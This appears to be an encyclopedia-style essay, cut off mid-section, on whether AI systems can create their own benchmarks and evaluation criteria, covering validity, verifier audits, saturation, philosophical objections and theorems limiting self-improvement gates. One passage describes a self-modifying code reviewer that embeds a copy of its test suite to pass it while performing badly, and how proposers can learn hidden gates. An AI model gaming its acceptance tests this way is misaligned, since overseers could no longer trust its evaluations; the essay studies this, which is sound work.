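# Whether AI systems can create new evaluation criteria and benchmarks on their own

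## What an evaluation consists of, and what creating one would mean

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a procedure for measuring how well the system does something or how it behaves. The most common form is the benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and some also use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. For a long time people wrote these tests, but AI systems now do some of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and found that 31.2% of them used material generated by a language model. AI systems now also audit existing tests and assemble whole benchmarks. Researchers disagree about how much of this a machine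 can do without people, partly because the word "create" covers several kinds of work.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a software company is considering buying an AI code reviewer. Programmers on a shared project submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and comments on before the change goes in. The AI would do the reading and commenting, and the company wants to know whether it does this well.

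The company first has to decide what "good" means. The ability or quality that an evaluation is supposed to measure is called the construct, and here it could be catching bugs, keeping the code tidy or teaching junior programmers. The company chooses catching bugs, which it cannot measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such abilities with a person's height, which can be measured directly. The company therefore needs an operationalisation, which turns the construct into concrete tasks and a scoring rule. It collects 400 old pull requests, each of which introduced a bug that programmers later found and fixed. Each pull request is an item, a single task in the benchmark. The AI reviewer sees the change, gets no hint that anything is wrong with it, and writes its comments.

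The verifier, the program or model that scores an answer, then checks whether the comments catch the bug. When a system writes code, the verifier usually runs the code against a set of tests. Review comments are prose, so the company uses a second language model to compare them with a description of the known bug. When an answer has no single correct form, the verifier often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Bean and colleagues divide benchmarks in much the same way. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

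The easiest step for designers to skip is checking the test's validity, the degree to which its scores reflect the construct and not something else. If most of the 400 bugs were in the longest file of the pull request, a reviewer that always flagged the longest file would score well despite being useless. Designers can look for such problems by checking that scores correlate much more with scores on other bug-finding tests than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of validity.

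Verifiers are often wrong too. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, also audits official ones. In the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the verifiers for 27 of the 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with a piece missing. Scores alone don't reveal these errors. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that a low score is weak evidence of a hard test, because broken tasks, impossible requirements and faulty graders also produce low scores. Models can do some of the checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool in which a language model compares a benchmark's components with one another and lists suspected defects, each with an estimate of how likely it is to be real.

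A benchmark also has to tell systems apart. Discrimination is how well an item or a benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Saturation is the state in which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on it. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, s₁ − s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. For the standard error they use

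SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ],

where m is the square root of the number of items, a deliberate damping that keeps very large benchmarks from looking too precise. With the company's 400 items, m is 20. If the best AI reviewer catches 92% of the bugs and the fifth-best 90%, the index comes to about 0.95, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation. If the fifth-best catches only 70%, the index is about 0.03.

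The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other. Five reviewers that each caught a third of the bugs would also produce a high value, even though each missed most of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and use "saturation" only when the top scores cluster near the maximum. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied had saturated. A test can also discriminate well between reviewers without being valid, as the test with the bugs in the longest file might.

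### Five acts, from applying a standard to replacing one

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that separates steps AI researchers tend to combine: defining a vague concept explicitly, building an instrument to measure it, using the instrument, and questioning whether the results mean anything. In the code reviewer example, a machine might do five distinct things.

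A model might apply a checklist it is given. The company gives it the comments and a list of questions (does a comment name the faulty function, does it describe the failure?), and the model answers them. Whoever wrote the checklist has already decided what counts as good, but applying it well can still be hard. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers labelled 60 AI-written reviews, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

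An AI system might keep the existing checklist as the standard and add new test items by searching the project's history for more pull requests that introduced bugs.

Writing a scoring rule for a stated construct takes more judgement. A model told only to measure "catching bugs that matter" has to decide whether a false alarm should lower the score and whether a crash should count for more than a misspelt error message. These choices can reverse the results. Pereira and colleagues scored the same reviews by the share of known defects that a reviewer finds and by the share of its comments that are useful. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, scored 78.0% for usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known defects, ahead of just one of the eight other systems.

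Choosing the construct means deciding whether the evaluation should measure bug-finding at all. A model making that choice might conclude that the company should care more about whether junior programmers learn from their reviews. There is no answer key to check that conclusion against, and human designers disagree too. Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition.

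Creating an evaluation can also mean replacing a standard after finding that it rewards the wrong thing. Say the company's first benchmark gave points for comments that resembled those left by human reviewers. Human reviewers often complain about variable names, so an AI reviewer could raise its score by doing the same while missing bugs. To discover this, someone has to compare the scores with other evidence, and then build a better test.

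Yang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that most code-review benchmarks use human comments as the ground truth, although these comments miss real problems and include nitpicks that programmers accept for social reasons. Their replacement, CRBugBench, consists of 1,800 tasks built around bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. On its public part, the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, against 47.7% for a model five months older, so the benchmark can distinguish between systems.

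OpenAI has changed its recommended coding benchmark twice in 2026. In February, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentioned, and this made many correct solutions fail. OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. On 8 July it withdrew that advice after concluding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

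### Novelty and autonomy

A machine can do any of these acts with more or less autonomy, depending on who supplied the goal and the source material and who gave the final acceptance. This is separate from novelty, which depends on the result. An engineer could dictate a construct that nobody had ever measured and have a model write the items, making the benchmark new without any independence on the model's part. A model left entirely alone could also decide to measure bug-finding in the usual way, which would be independent but not new.

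In their AutoBenchmark project, Li and colleagues deliberately varied how much direction humans gave the AI agents building benchmarks. They used four levels: no direction beyond a set of general rules; one sentence of intent; a detailed specification with a selected list of sources; and that specification plus advice during the work. The table shows the least and most direction given at the start of a run, alongside the cases above.

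| Case | Goal | Source material | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench (Yang and colleagues) | Researchers | Bugs that developers had found and fixed | Researchers, from a sample of 40 tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro audit (OpenAI) | OpenAI | The existing benchmark and models' attempts at it | A researcher in one review, software engineers in another |
| AutoBenchmark, detailed specification (Li and colleagues) | Human specification | Human selection, plus the agent's own search | Model judges |
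| AutoBenchmark, no direction (Li and colleagues) | The agent, within general rules | The agent's own search | Model judges |

In CRBugBench, models and people each did part of the work. A language model cut 8,639 discussion threads down to 865 that concerned bugs, and a panel of three models scores the reviews. People chose the construct, deciding to measure bugs instead of resemblance to human comments. People also found the original bugs and inspected a sample of 40 tasks, 37 of which were valid. The claim that AI can create benchmarks is therefore fair for much of the item-building here but false for the choice of construct.

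In OpenAI's July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, machines similarly did much of the fault-finding, while OpenAI's staff decided what the faults meant for the standard. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks from 731, and AI agents then ran tests and inspected files. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and this process marked 200 as broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks marked 249 as broken.

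The AutoBenchmark run without direction goes furthest, because the agent chooses which construct to measure. However, the agent doesn't set the standards for an acceptable benchmark. The judges are models, but they apply five criteria that Li and colleagues chose, including validity, feasibility and usefulness. The last column doesn't show this human contribution.

### Self-programming

The same problem arises inside any program that rewrites itself. In self-programming, a system writes or changes its own code, including the code that decides which changes to keep. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2012), which describes a project to give a small humanoid robot general intelligence, defines the term more narrowly. The code must run on a processor roughly as flexible as a universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm. An automatic process, rather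 than a human designer, must also determine the order of the instructions.

Producing code automatically is easier than judging it. AGINAO strings instructions together at random under about thirty hand-written constraints, and most of the results are worthless, so it needs a way to sort them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern in more recent systems, in which an agent proposes a change to itself and a gate, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, accepts or rejects it. The gate is an evaluation whose construct is "better than the present version". If people wrote the gate and it never changes, the system is only applying criteria it was given, however much of its other code it rewrites.

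Skaba gives an example where this is harmless. A machine could search for a faster way to factor large numbers, since checking a candidate only takes multiplying the factors back together. Nobody knows the corresponding test for general intelligence. AGINAO instead uses a formula that Skaba, not the robot, chose from information theory. A routine that sorts its inputs into matches and non-matches scores −p log₂ p, where p is the share of matches. If the 26 letters of the alphabet turned up equally often, a routine that detected a vertical bar, which Skaba counts in 14 of them, would score about 0.48, and a routine for one particular letter about 0.18. The robot therefore tends to keep routines that pick out common features.

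He also claims, for a practical reason, that no system can program itself from scratch and that a handcrafted core must always lie underneath. Code that can do anything can also crash or loop forever, so something simpler and more stable has to run it. Yet he accepts that a future system might learn its own core and rewrite it. His claim is therefore about how self-programming has to begin, and it leaves open whether the test for keeping changes must remain under human control.

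Some hold that machines only apply standards that people have given them. On this view, the philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly, writing in MIT Technology Review in 2019, denied that a machine could change what we understand music to be, as the composer Arnold Schoenberg did. Moser and colleagues rely on a theorem that if programs may behave in any way at all, no acceptance test that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Others point out that agents like those of Li and colleagues already create benchmarks, from choosing what to measure to producing a working, graded test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let a system replace its own evaluators, provided that each new one does better against an anchor, a fixed set of outside facts or human judgements.

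## The view that machines can only apply standards they are given

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Kelly argues that a machine can do well by an existing standard but can't change what people count as good. His essay is about music, games and mathematics and never mentions benchmarks, but the claim about standards his case rests on also matters for evaluation. If he is right, an AI system could write any number of test items and still never create a criterion in the full sense.

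### Bach, Schoenberg and the machine that rewrites its rules

Kelly starts by separating creativity from novelty. A toddler at the piano may hit a sequence of notes that nobody has played before, but nobody would call the toddler a creative composer. Kelly counts a new idea as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good, which may take generations.

He then contrasts machine imitations of Bach with Schoenberg's innovations. Deep-learning programs trained on Bach's chorales can produce new ones that fool experts. Kelly allows that some experts might even prefer the machine's music to Bach's, but they can make that judgement only because a standard for such music already exists. Schoenberg changed the standard itself. He arranged the twelve notes of the scale by rules that let none of them dominate, which broke with the accepted idea of good music. The audience rioted at a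 concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913, but other musicians later absorbed his techniques into film scores, Broadway musicals and jazz.

Kelly says that programmers could easily build a machine that composes music as strange as Schoenberg's, using an algorithm that modifies its own rules of composition. But he denies that people could take the result as they took Schoenberg's music, in which they heard a vision of what the world should be. The composer need not have consciously intended this vision, but listeners must be able to interpret the work that way. Kelly thinks that interpreting a machine's music that way would be a mistake. A monkey that happened to type out *Othello* would not be a great playwright, and he thinks an algorithm's output no more expresses a vision of human good than the monkey's typing does.

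The monkey is a poor comparison because it produces *Othello* by accident and would produce gibberish the next day. A program that changed its rules when listeners tired of the old ones, and kept the changes they came to value, would get its results systematically. Kelly therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that nothing an algorithm does can express a view, and his reason is that algorithms are not moral agents. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the author of a standard, not about whether the standard is new or good.

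Kelly also limits his claim mainly to deep learning and its computational successors, and he accepts that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would be human in the relevant way. He admits that people may one day credit machines with creativity, as they once credited lifeless totems with great power. He thinks this would show that people had demeaned themselves rather than that machines had overtaken them.

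This last admission creates a difficulty for Kelly. He made acceptance by a community a condition of creativity, and whether a community accepts something is a fact about the community. If musicians took up a machine's way of composing and began to judge other pieces by it, the standard for music would have changed, even if Kelly were right that they should have refused. Shevlin is more relaxed about such changes, arguing from the history of technology in *The artist is dead, AI killed them* that new tools always extend the definition of art. Kelly agrees that tools shape art, and he compares AI to Miles Davis's trumpet, which can help to change what people listen for even though it has no vision of the good.

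### Go, bridges and proofs

Kelly's example from games is AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at the game of Go. Experts learned from its play that opening moves they had long thought bad could lead to victory, and Kelly agrees that this was creative in an important sense. But a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins, and no player can change that. He therefore calls Go a "toy domain", from which we can learn little about art or politics, where nothing corresponds to winning.

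However, Go players use more than one standard, and AlphaGo changed some of them. Long before a game ends, players judge an opening by rules of thumb about which positions are promising. AlphaGo's victories showed that some of these rules were wrong. Players could tell that they had something to learn from the program because winning was still the final standard.

Similarly, in an evaluation, the construct (what is being measured) corresponds to winning, and the operationalisation (how it is measured) corresponds to the rules of thumb. A model asked to measure how well code reviewers catch important bugs might find that a familiar scoring rule reflects this ability poorly, and write a better one. Kelly's argument is compatible with this. It concerns the choice of construct, where there is no agreed result to appeal to.

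The parallel with Go is imperfect because people can't directly see how good a code reviewer is, as they can see who won a game. Engineering is a closer match. Kelly places it between games and music because people can see whether a bridge falls down, but can use such tests only once somebody has specified the problem fairly well. Once Yang and colleagues had chosen confirmed bugs as their standard, they could show that human comments were a poor ground truth. They could not have used data about bugs to decide whether finding bugs mattered more than teaching junior programmers.

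Mathematics looks like a harder case for Kelly, since a theorem is true or false regardless of anyone's vision of the world. He begins with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked thousands of types of map. For Kelly, this was a machine repeating a boring task a huge number of times. He then imagines a machine that settles a famous open problem on its own. If experts can follow the proof, the machine might deserve to be called a creative mathematician, but it won't have left people far behind, because they understand what it did. If even the best experts can't follow it, Kelly says it isn't a proof, since proving something means proving it to someone.

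This reasoning is flawed because following a proof can be easier than finding one, just as checking an answer is much easier than finding it in Skaba's factoring example. A machine could be far better than people at finding proofs that people can follow.

In 2026 AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems, as Kelly had imagined. This showed that machines can do more than routine mathematics, which Kelly hadn't denied. It doesn't settle the dispute about standards, because mathematicians had decided long before that these problems were worth solving and that a solution required a proof.

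Kelly writes that Srinivasa Ramanujan, Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck reshaped mathematics by introducing new forms of reasoning and convincing others that these mattered. His examples suggest that there would be stronger evidence that AI systems can create standards if one introduced a kind of argument or question by which mathematicians then judged other work.

The standard of proof could also shift if mathematicians began to accept proofs that a computer had checked but no person could follow. Kelly foresees this and objects that it would reduce mathematics to a single bit of information, yes or no. Yet in that case mathematicians would lower or extend the standard themselves in response to what machines could do, rather than adopt a change that machines had proposed.

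### Whether rules can come only from other rules

Kelly concedes that a machine could produce a new set of rules. *AI is not enough*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 February 2012 by a user called benjayk, does not concede this. Benjayk supposes that some problem has an algorithmic solution and asks whether another algorithm or something non-algorithmic picks out that solution. An AI system has only algorithms, so it has to use another algorithm, and something must have picked out that one as well. Benjayk argues that this chain can't go back forever, so it must start with something that doesn't follow rules, and concludes that AI alone can never drive an endless growth of general intelligence.

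His main example is arithmetic. The axioms of the natural numbers include the statements that zero is a number and that every number has a successor. He argues that no algorithm can derive these axioms from anything weaker, and that people accept them because they simply see that they make sense. Applied to evaluations, the argument would be that a model can write a scoring rule only by following a rule for writing scoring rules, which ultimately comes from a person.

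Readers voted *AI is not enough* down to −37, and their replies clarify the issue more than the post does. One reader pointed out that a single non-algorithmic event at the start would end the regress. If the finger of God put intelligence into a machine, that machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, all by algorithm. So the argument gives no reason to think that people must keep intervening.

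The same commenter also argued that a system with fixed rules can produce new ones. A processor may handle only 32-bit numbers at each step, yet a program can combine many steps to calculate with far larger numbers. Similarly, a program whose basic instructions never change can produce axioms and rules that appear nowhere in those instructions. Nobody can derive the axioms of arithmetic inside arithmetic without assuming them, but Giuseppe Peano, who formalised them, arrived at them by some process in his brain, and as far as anyone knows that process could be algorithmic.

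A program with three fixed instructions could produce a scoring rule that nobody wrote. It would list features of review comments, such as their length and whether they name a function. It would then check which features best predict that developers went on to fix a real bug, and combine those features into a score. The form of the resulting rule may surprise the person who wrote the instructions.

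Benjayk has an answer to this, which is that the new rules merely follow from the old ones. When a commenter mentioned programs that generate other programs, he replied that something still has to select the useful one. This is the version of the regress argument that matters most here, because selecting is evaluating. In the imaginary program, the instruction to look for features that predict real bug fixes does the selecting, and a person supplied it. A more elaborate program might revise that instruction too, but it would need some further test to decide whether the revision was an improvement. The regress argument therefore does establish something modest: unless a system chooses at random, it can't have chosen every one of its criteria, since it needs at least one to choose by. (Whether it can ever prove that a revision is an improvement is a separate matter, on which the undecidability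 theorems bear.)

But people are in the same position. Infants don't choose their first likes and dislikes, and adults revise their standards using other standards that they got from evolution, their parents and their culture. One commenter applied the argument to people, saying that if they think non-algorithmically, something must have picked out their non-algorithmic method, and so on back until the chain ends in an algorithm. Benjayk answered that the human chain ends in something indeterminate, which he said quantum mechanics hints at. That answer doesn't help him much, because a random event is no better a source of standards than a rule is, and a computer can use random events too.

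Later in the thread he conceded that his argument fails if the laws of nature already amount to an algorithm from which everything else follows. He doesn't believe they do, because he thinks there is a deeper order behind them. By then the disagreement was about the nature of the universe and had little to do with what computers can do.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, distinguishes "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can consciously act on, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as the law that a person squeaks when pinched. People clearly have no complete set of rules of conduct, and because they can't state one, they find it hard to believe that they follow rules. Laws of behaviour may still govern them completely. The same distinction applies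 to a language model. Fixed arithmetic determines its output, but no programmer wrote rules for judging a code review.

### Lovelace and Boden

The view that machines only carry out instructions is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace stated it in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In one of these notes, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

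Turing took this up as one of nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. He agreed that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but pointed out that this doesn't show that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine, including any that could originate things. Turing also answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be sure his own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by his teachers, and that machines often surprised him. A person who gives a machine instructions doesn't automatically know everything that follows from them, and Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to forget this.

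These replies answer the claim that machines can't produce anything new, and answer it well, but they are less effective against the claim that machines can't produce a new standard, because a result can surprise everyone and still serve a purpose that somebody else chose. Turing expected machines to modify their own programs soon, but to achieve "some purpose more effectively". He also proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, so a person still does the evaluating, at least at the start. Turing did hope that education would eventually produce the equivalent of an adult mind, though, and adults often reject their teachers' standards.

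Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, made the more specific objection in *Artificial Creativity* (2015) that AI "can't decide what's relevant". She admired some computer art, such as Ernest Edmonds's stripes of changing colour, but thought it succeeded because it didn't depend on cultural associations. A good DJ uses those associations, and might follow the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby", a bitter song about loneliness, with something sickly sweet so that the audience enjoys the irony. She said Pandora, a music-streaming service, couldn't do this because computers lacked semantic understanding and literary knowledge.

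This was a fair description of software in 2015, but it no longer holds. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could discern the emotions and intentions of characters in a short story (Brainard, *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*). Current models can easily explain why a sugary song after "Eleanor Rigby" is ironic. That doesn't mean they have good judgement about what is relevant in an evaluation, but Boden's objection concerns a skill that researchers can test, and it loses force as models improve. Kelly's objection isn't about skill, so better models don't weaken it in the same way.

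### Programs that judge their own discoveries

Researchers in computational creativity, the field that studies whether software can be creative, have worked on programs that judge the value of their own results. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) considers how a program might recognise a valuable result that it wasn't looking for, and gives the Post-it note as one example. In 1968 Spencer Silver, whose task was to glue aeroplanes together, produced an adhesive that peeled off easily, and no one was sure what to do with it. Five years later Arthur Fry used it to make a sticky bookmark, and people now judged the same glue by a different standard.

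To make a lucky discovery without human help, a program would have to notice an unexpected event, take an interest in it, explain it, connect it to a problem it might solve, and judge its value. The scholar Pek van Andel had argued that this was impossible because serendipity that can be programmed is no longer serendipity. In his view, a computer can at most alert its user that something unforeseen has happened. Corneli and colleagues reply that people cannot be guaranteed to make lucky discoveries either, but that a suitable design can make such discoveries more likely.

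They used their scheme to assess six existing systems and concluded that giving programs this potential was feasible, but they call the practical benefits speculation. They found that most earlier work had aimed to give users pleasant surprises and had left the users to judge the results. Their paper is therefore a reasonable answer to van Andel's argument that such a program is impossible, but weak evidence that a program can replace its designers' standard with a better one.

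Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, argues that the goal and the criteria for success are more or less fixed in routine problem-solving but not in creative work. A creative machine would therefore need to do more than assess itself. It would have to identify what was wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and then redraw the boundaries of the problem. The ability to modify itself would not be enough. Zeng is not asking whether machines are conscious, so researchers could check several of his conditions by watching what a system does. Some others, such as living well alongside people, would be much harder to test.

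### Producing a standard, having reasons for it and getting it accepted

These arguments often conflate three claims: that a machine can't produce a new standard, that it can't have reasons for one, and that it can't get one accepted. A person can consistently believe any one of these and reject the others, and evidence bears on each differently.

Benjayk and Lovelace deny that a machine can produce a new standard. One clear counterexample would refute them, but novelty alone is too easy a test, since a program that combined scoring rules at random would soon produce one that nobody had used. A more interesting test is whether a model can produce a scoring rule that is both new and better. Researchers could give the model some data and check whether its rule predicted results the model hadn't seen. A sceptic could still say that the model had found the idea in its training data, which contain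 a great deal of human writing about measurement. That is possible in any particular case, but Turing's point about the seed counts against it as a general objection, because human designers of evaluations have also read other people's work.

Kelly's central claim is that machines can't have reasons, and Brainard defends a version of it in more detail. She borrows the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of an oyster, which can make a new and beautiful pearl but isn't creative. She argues that creativity requires agency and curiosity as well as novelty and value, and defines curiosity as a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge and understanding. She concludes that the language models available in summer 2023 plausibly met the requirements of novelty and value but lacked agency and curiosity. She doesn't think they lacked these merely because they were artificial, so her conclusion might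 not hold for later systems.

Experiments can address part of this. Suppose a model says that its scoring rule penalises false alarms because developers stop reading reviews that contain too many of them. Researchers could then give it data from a company where developers read every comment. Dropping the penalty would show that the stated reason had some effect on the rule, while keeping it would mean the reason probably had none. Even if the model dropped the penalty, that wouldn't show that it cared whether developers read its reviews, and someone who thinks that having a reason requires caring, or being a moral agent, wouldn't accept the result as evidence that the model had one.

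For evaluations, this matters less than it does for art. A benchmark that correctly predicts which AI reviewer will catch the most bugs is valid whatever lay behind its design, just as a pearl is no less beautiful because an oyster made it. Reasons matter more when a machine proposes a new construct to measure, because no later result can show that the choice was correct, and people will want to know why they should adopt it. Kelly makes a similar point about physics. George FitzGerald, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré wrote down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, but Einstein gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could explain it to others. Kelly thinks a machine that persuaded physicists as well as Einstein did would deserve the dignity we give to a human being. But physicists can judge an argument without first settling the moral status of its source,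 and so can a company that reads a model's case for measuring how much junior programmers learn.

Whether people will accept a machine's standard is the most clearly empirical of these issues. Corneli and colleagues quote the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who held that creativity needs a culture with its own rules, a person who brings something new, and a field of experts who recognise its value. On this account, a machine's standard would never count as creative if experts never accepted it. If other researchers adopted benchmarks whose constructs an AI system had chosen, that would be evidence against the prediction that experts will never accept such a standard. It wouldn't refute Kelly's further claim that people demean themselves by treating machines this way, because that claim is about what people ought to do.

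A lack of adoption would be just as hard to interpret. Experts might reject a machine's criteria because the criteria are bad, or only because a machine wrote them. Researchers could tell these reasons apart by giving two groups of experts the same criteria and telling only one group that a machine wrote them.

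## The view that theorems limit a machine that judges its own changes

The regress argument left open whether a system that revises its own tests could ever be certain that a revision was an improvement. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic procedure can judge every possible change to a program correctly. Others have drawn much larger conclusions from related theorems, including that AI can never create anything new. People mostly accept the mathematics but disagree about what follows from it.

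### Why no gate can be right about every change

Moser and colleagues treat an AI agent as a program p and a proposed change as a new program q that would replace it. The true score, J(p), is how good p is by whatever standard people care about. A computer may be unable to calculate J, because finding out how an agent behaves in the long run could take unlimited testing. A procedure V, which they call a certifier, examines both programs and outputs V(p,q) = 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. Unlike J, V must be a computation that always finishes.

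A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, so V(p,q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p). It is complete if it accepts all of them, so J(q) > J(p) implies V(p,q) = 1. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. According to the theorem, no gate can be both.

The proof uses a very simple true score. Let J be 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let J be 0 otherwise. Take a program p that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now build a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p,q) and then acts as follows, where φ_q(0) is q's output on the input 0:

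φ_q(0) = 0 if V(p,q) = 1, and φ_q(0) = 1 if V(p,q) = 0.

V always reaches a verdict, so the gate either accepts or rejects q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

The program q has to run the gate on its own code, which can look suspicious. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code. Moser and colleagues have also written their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

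Suppose the company's AI code reviewer proposes new versions of itself, and a test suite determines which ones get installed. A new version could contain a copy of the test suite, run it on itself, and then review code badly if the result was a pass and well if it was a fail. Moser and colleagues present this as the extreme case of a familiar problem, in which a system learns what its evaluator rewards and exploits it. The two cases are only partly alike, because a system that exploits a test needs the test to have a flaw but doesn't need a copy of it.

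### Rice's theorem and some attempted escapes

The result is close to one that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always determine which programs have it. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is nearly a restatement of Rice's. They add a method for constructing a specific program that defeats a given gate, and they extend the result to tasks that look easier.

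One such task is to find a single improvement in a list that contains one, rather than judge every candidate. No procedure can do this in general, even if it can read the code that generates the list. For any search procedure, we can build a list that starts with a program q and continues with endless copies of p. The program q runs the search on this list, outputs 0 if the search picks q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it picks a copy of p or gives up, it has missed a real improvement.

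Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the gate may flip coins and give the wrong verdict up to a third of the time. If every sequence of flips leads to a verdict, a deterministic program can try all the sequences and return the more probable verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.

A company could also hide its gate from the system that proposes changes. The proposer then couldn't construct q, but q would still exist, so Moser and colleagues regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker that doesn't restore the guarantee. They add that a proposer can gradually learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its earlier ones. Still, a company may care more about the attackers it actually has than about a guarantee covering every possible program.

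Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies Rice's reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI with broadly human-like abilities. He argues that no computable procedure, including one run by the agent itself, can certify AGI both soundly and completely. He concludes that self-improvement plans are ill-posed if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality. By his own argument, the same limit applies to an outside examiner that follows a program. An agent can also improve without certifying that it is generally intelligent, just as a code reviewer can get better at finding bugs without proving that it will find every bug.

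### What time limits restore, and what they miss

The impossibility depends on letting programs run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees return if the gate considers at most B candidates, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and runs each for at most T steps, with all these limits set in advance. The bounded score J_T is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate can now run every candidate and return the first one with a higher bounded score than the present program. It always finishes, accepts only candidates that raise J_T, and finds one whenever one exists within its limits. The program q no longer causes a problem, because running the whole search inside itself would take more than T steps, so it would score 0.

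However, these guarantees apply to the bounded score J_T, not the true score J. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes, each of which raises J_T and lowers J. Their construction works for any even number of tasks, and the table shows it for six pull requests, each containing one bug. In this example, the company gives the AI reviewer one minute per pull request but would be willing to wait longer.

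| Version | Bugs found within a minute (bounded score) | Bugs found after the minute is up | Bugs missed | All bugs found (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version finds one more bug quickly but misses two that the previous version found slowly. A gate that measures the bounded score without error accepts all three changes, and the reviewer ends up finding half as many bugs as it did at first. No version contains a copy of the gate or does anything to deceive it.

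This is a more realistic danger than the self-referential q, because every practical test has limits of this kind. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the slow successes that the reviewer had lost. That works here because the time limit is what hid them. If the company's pull requests contained no security bugs, a reviewer could get worse at finding such bugs, and a larger time limit would not reveal it. A person or system would have to notice what was missing and write new test items.

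### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design that gives up completeness in order to be sound. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function u, which might be the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

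u(making this rewrite now) > u(keeping the present code).

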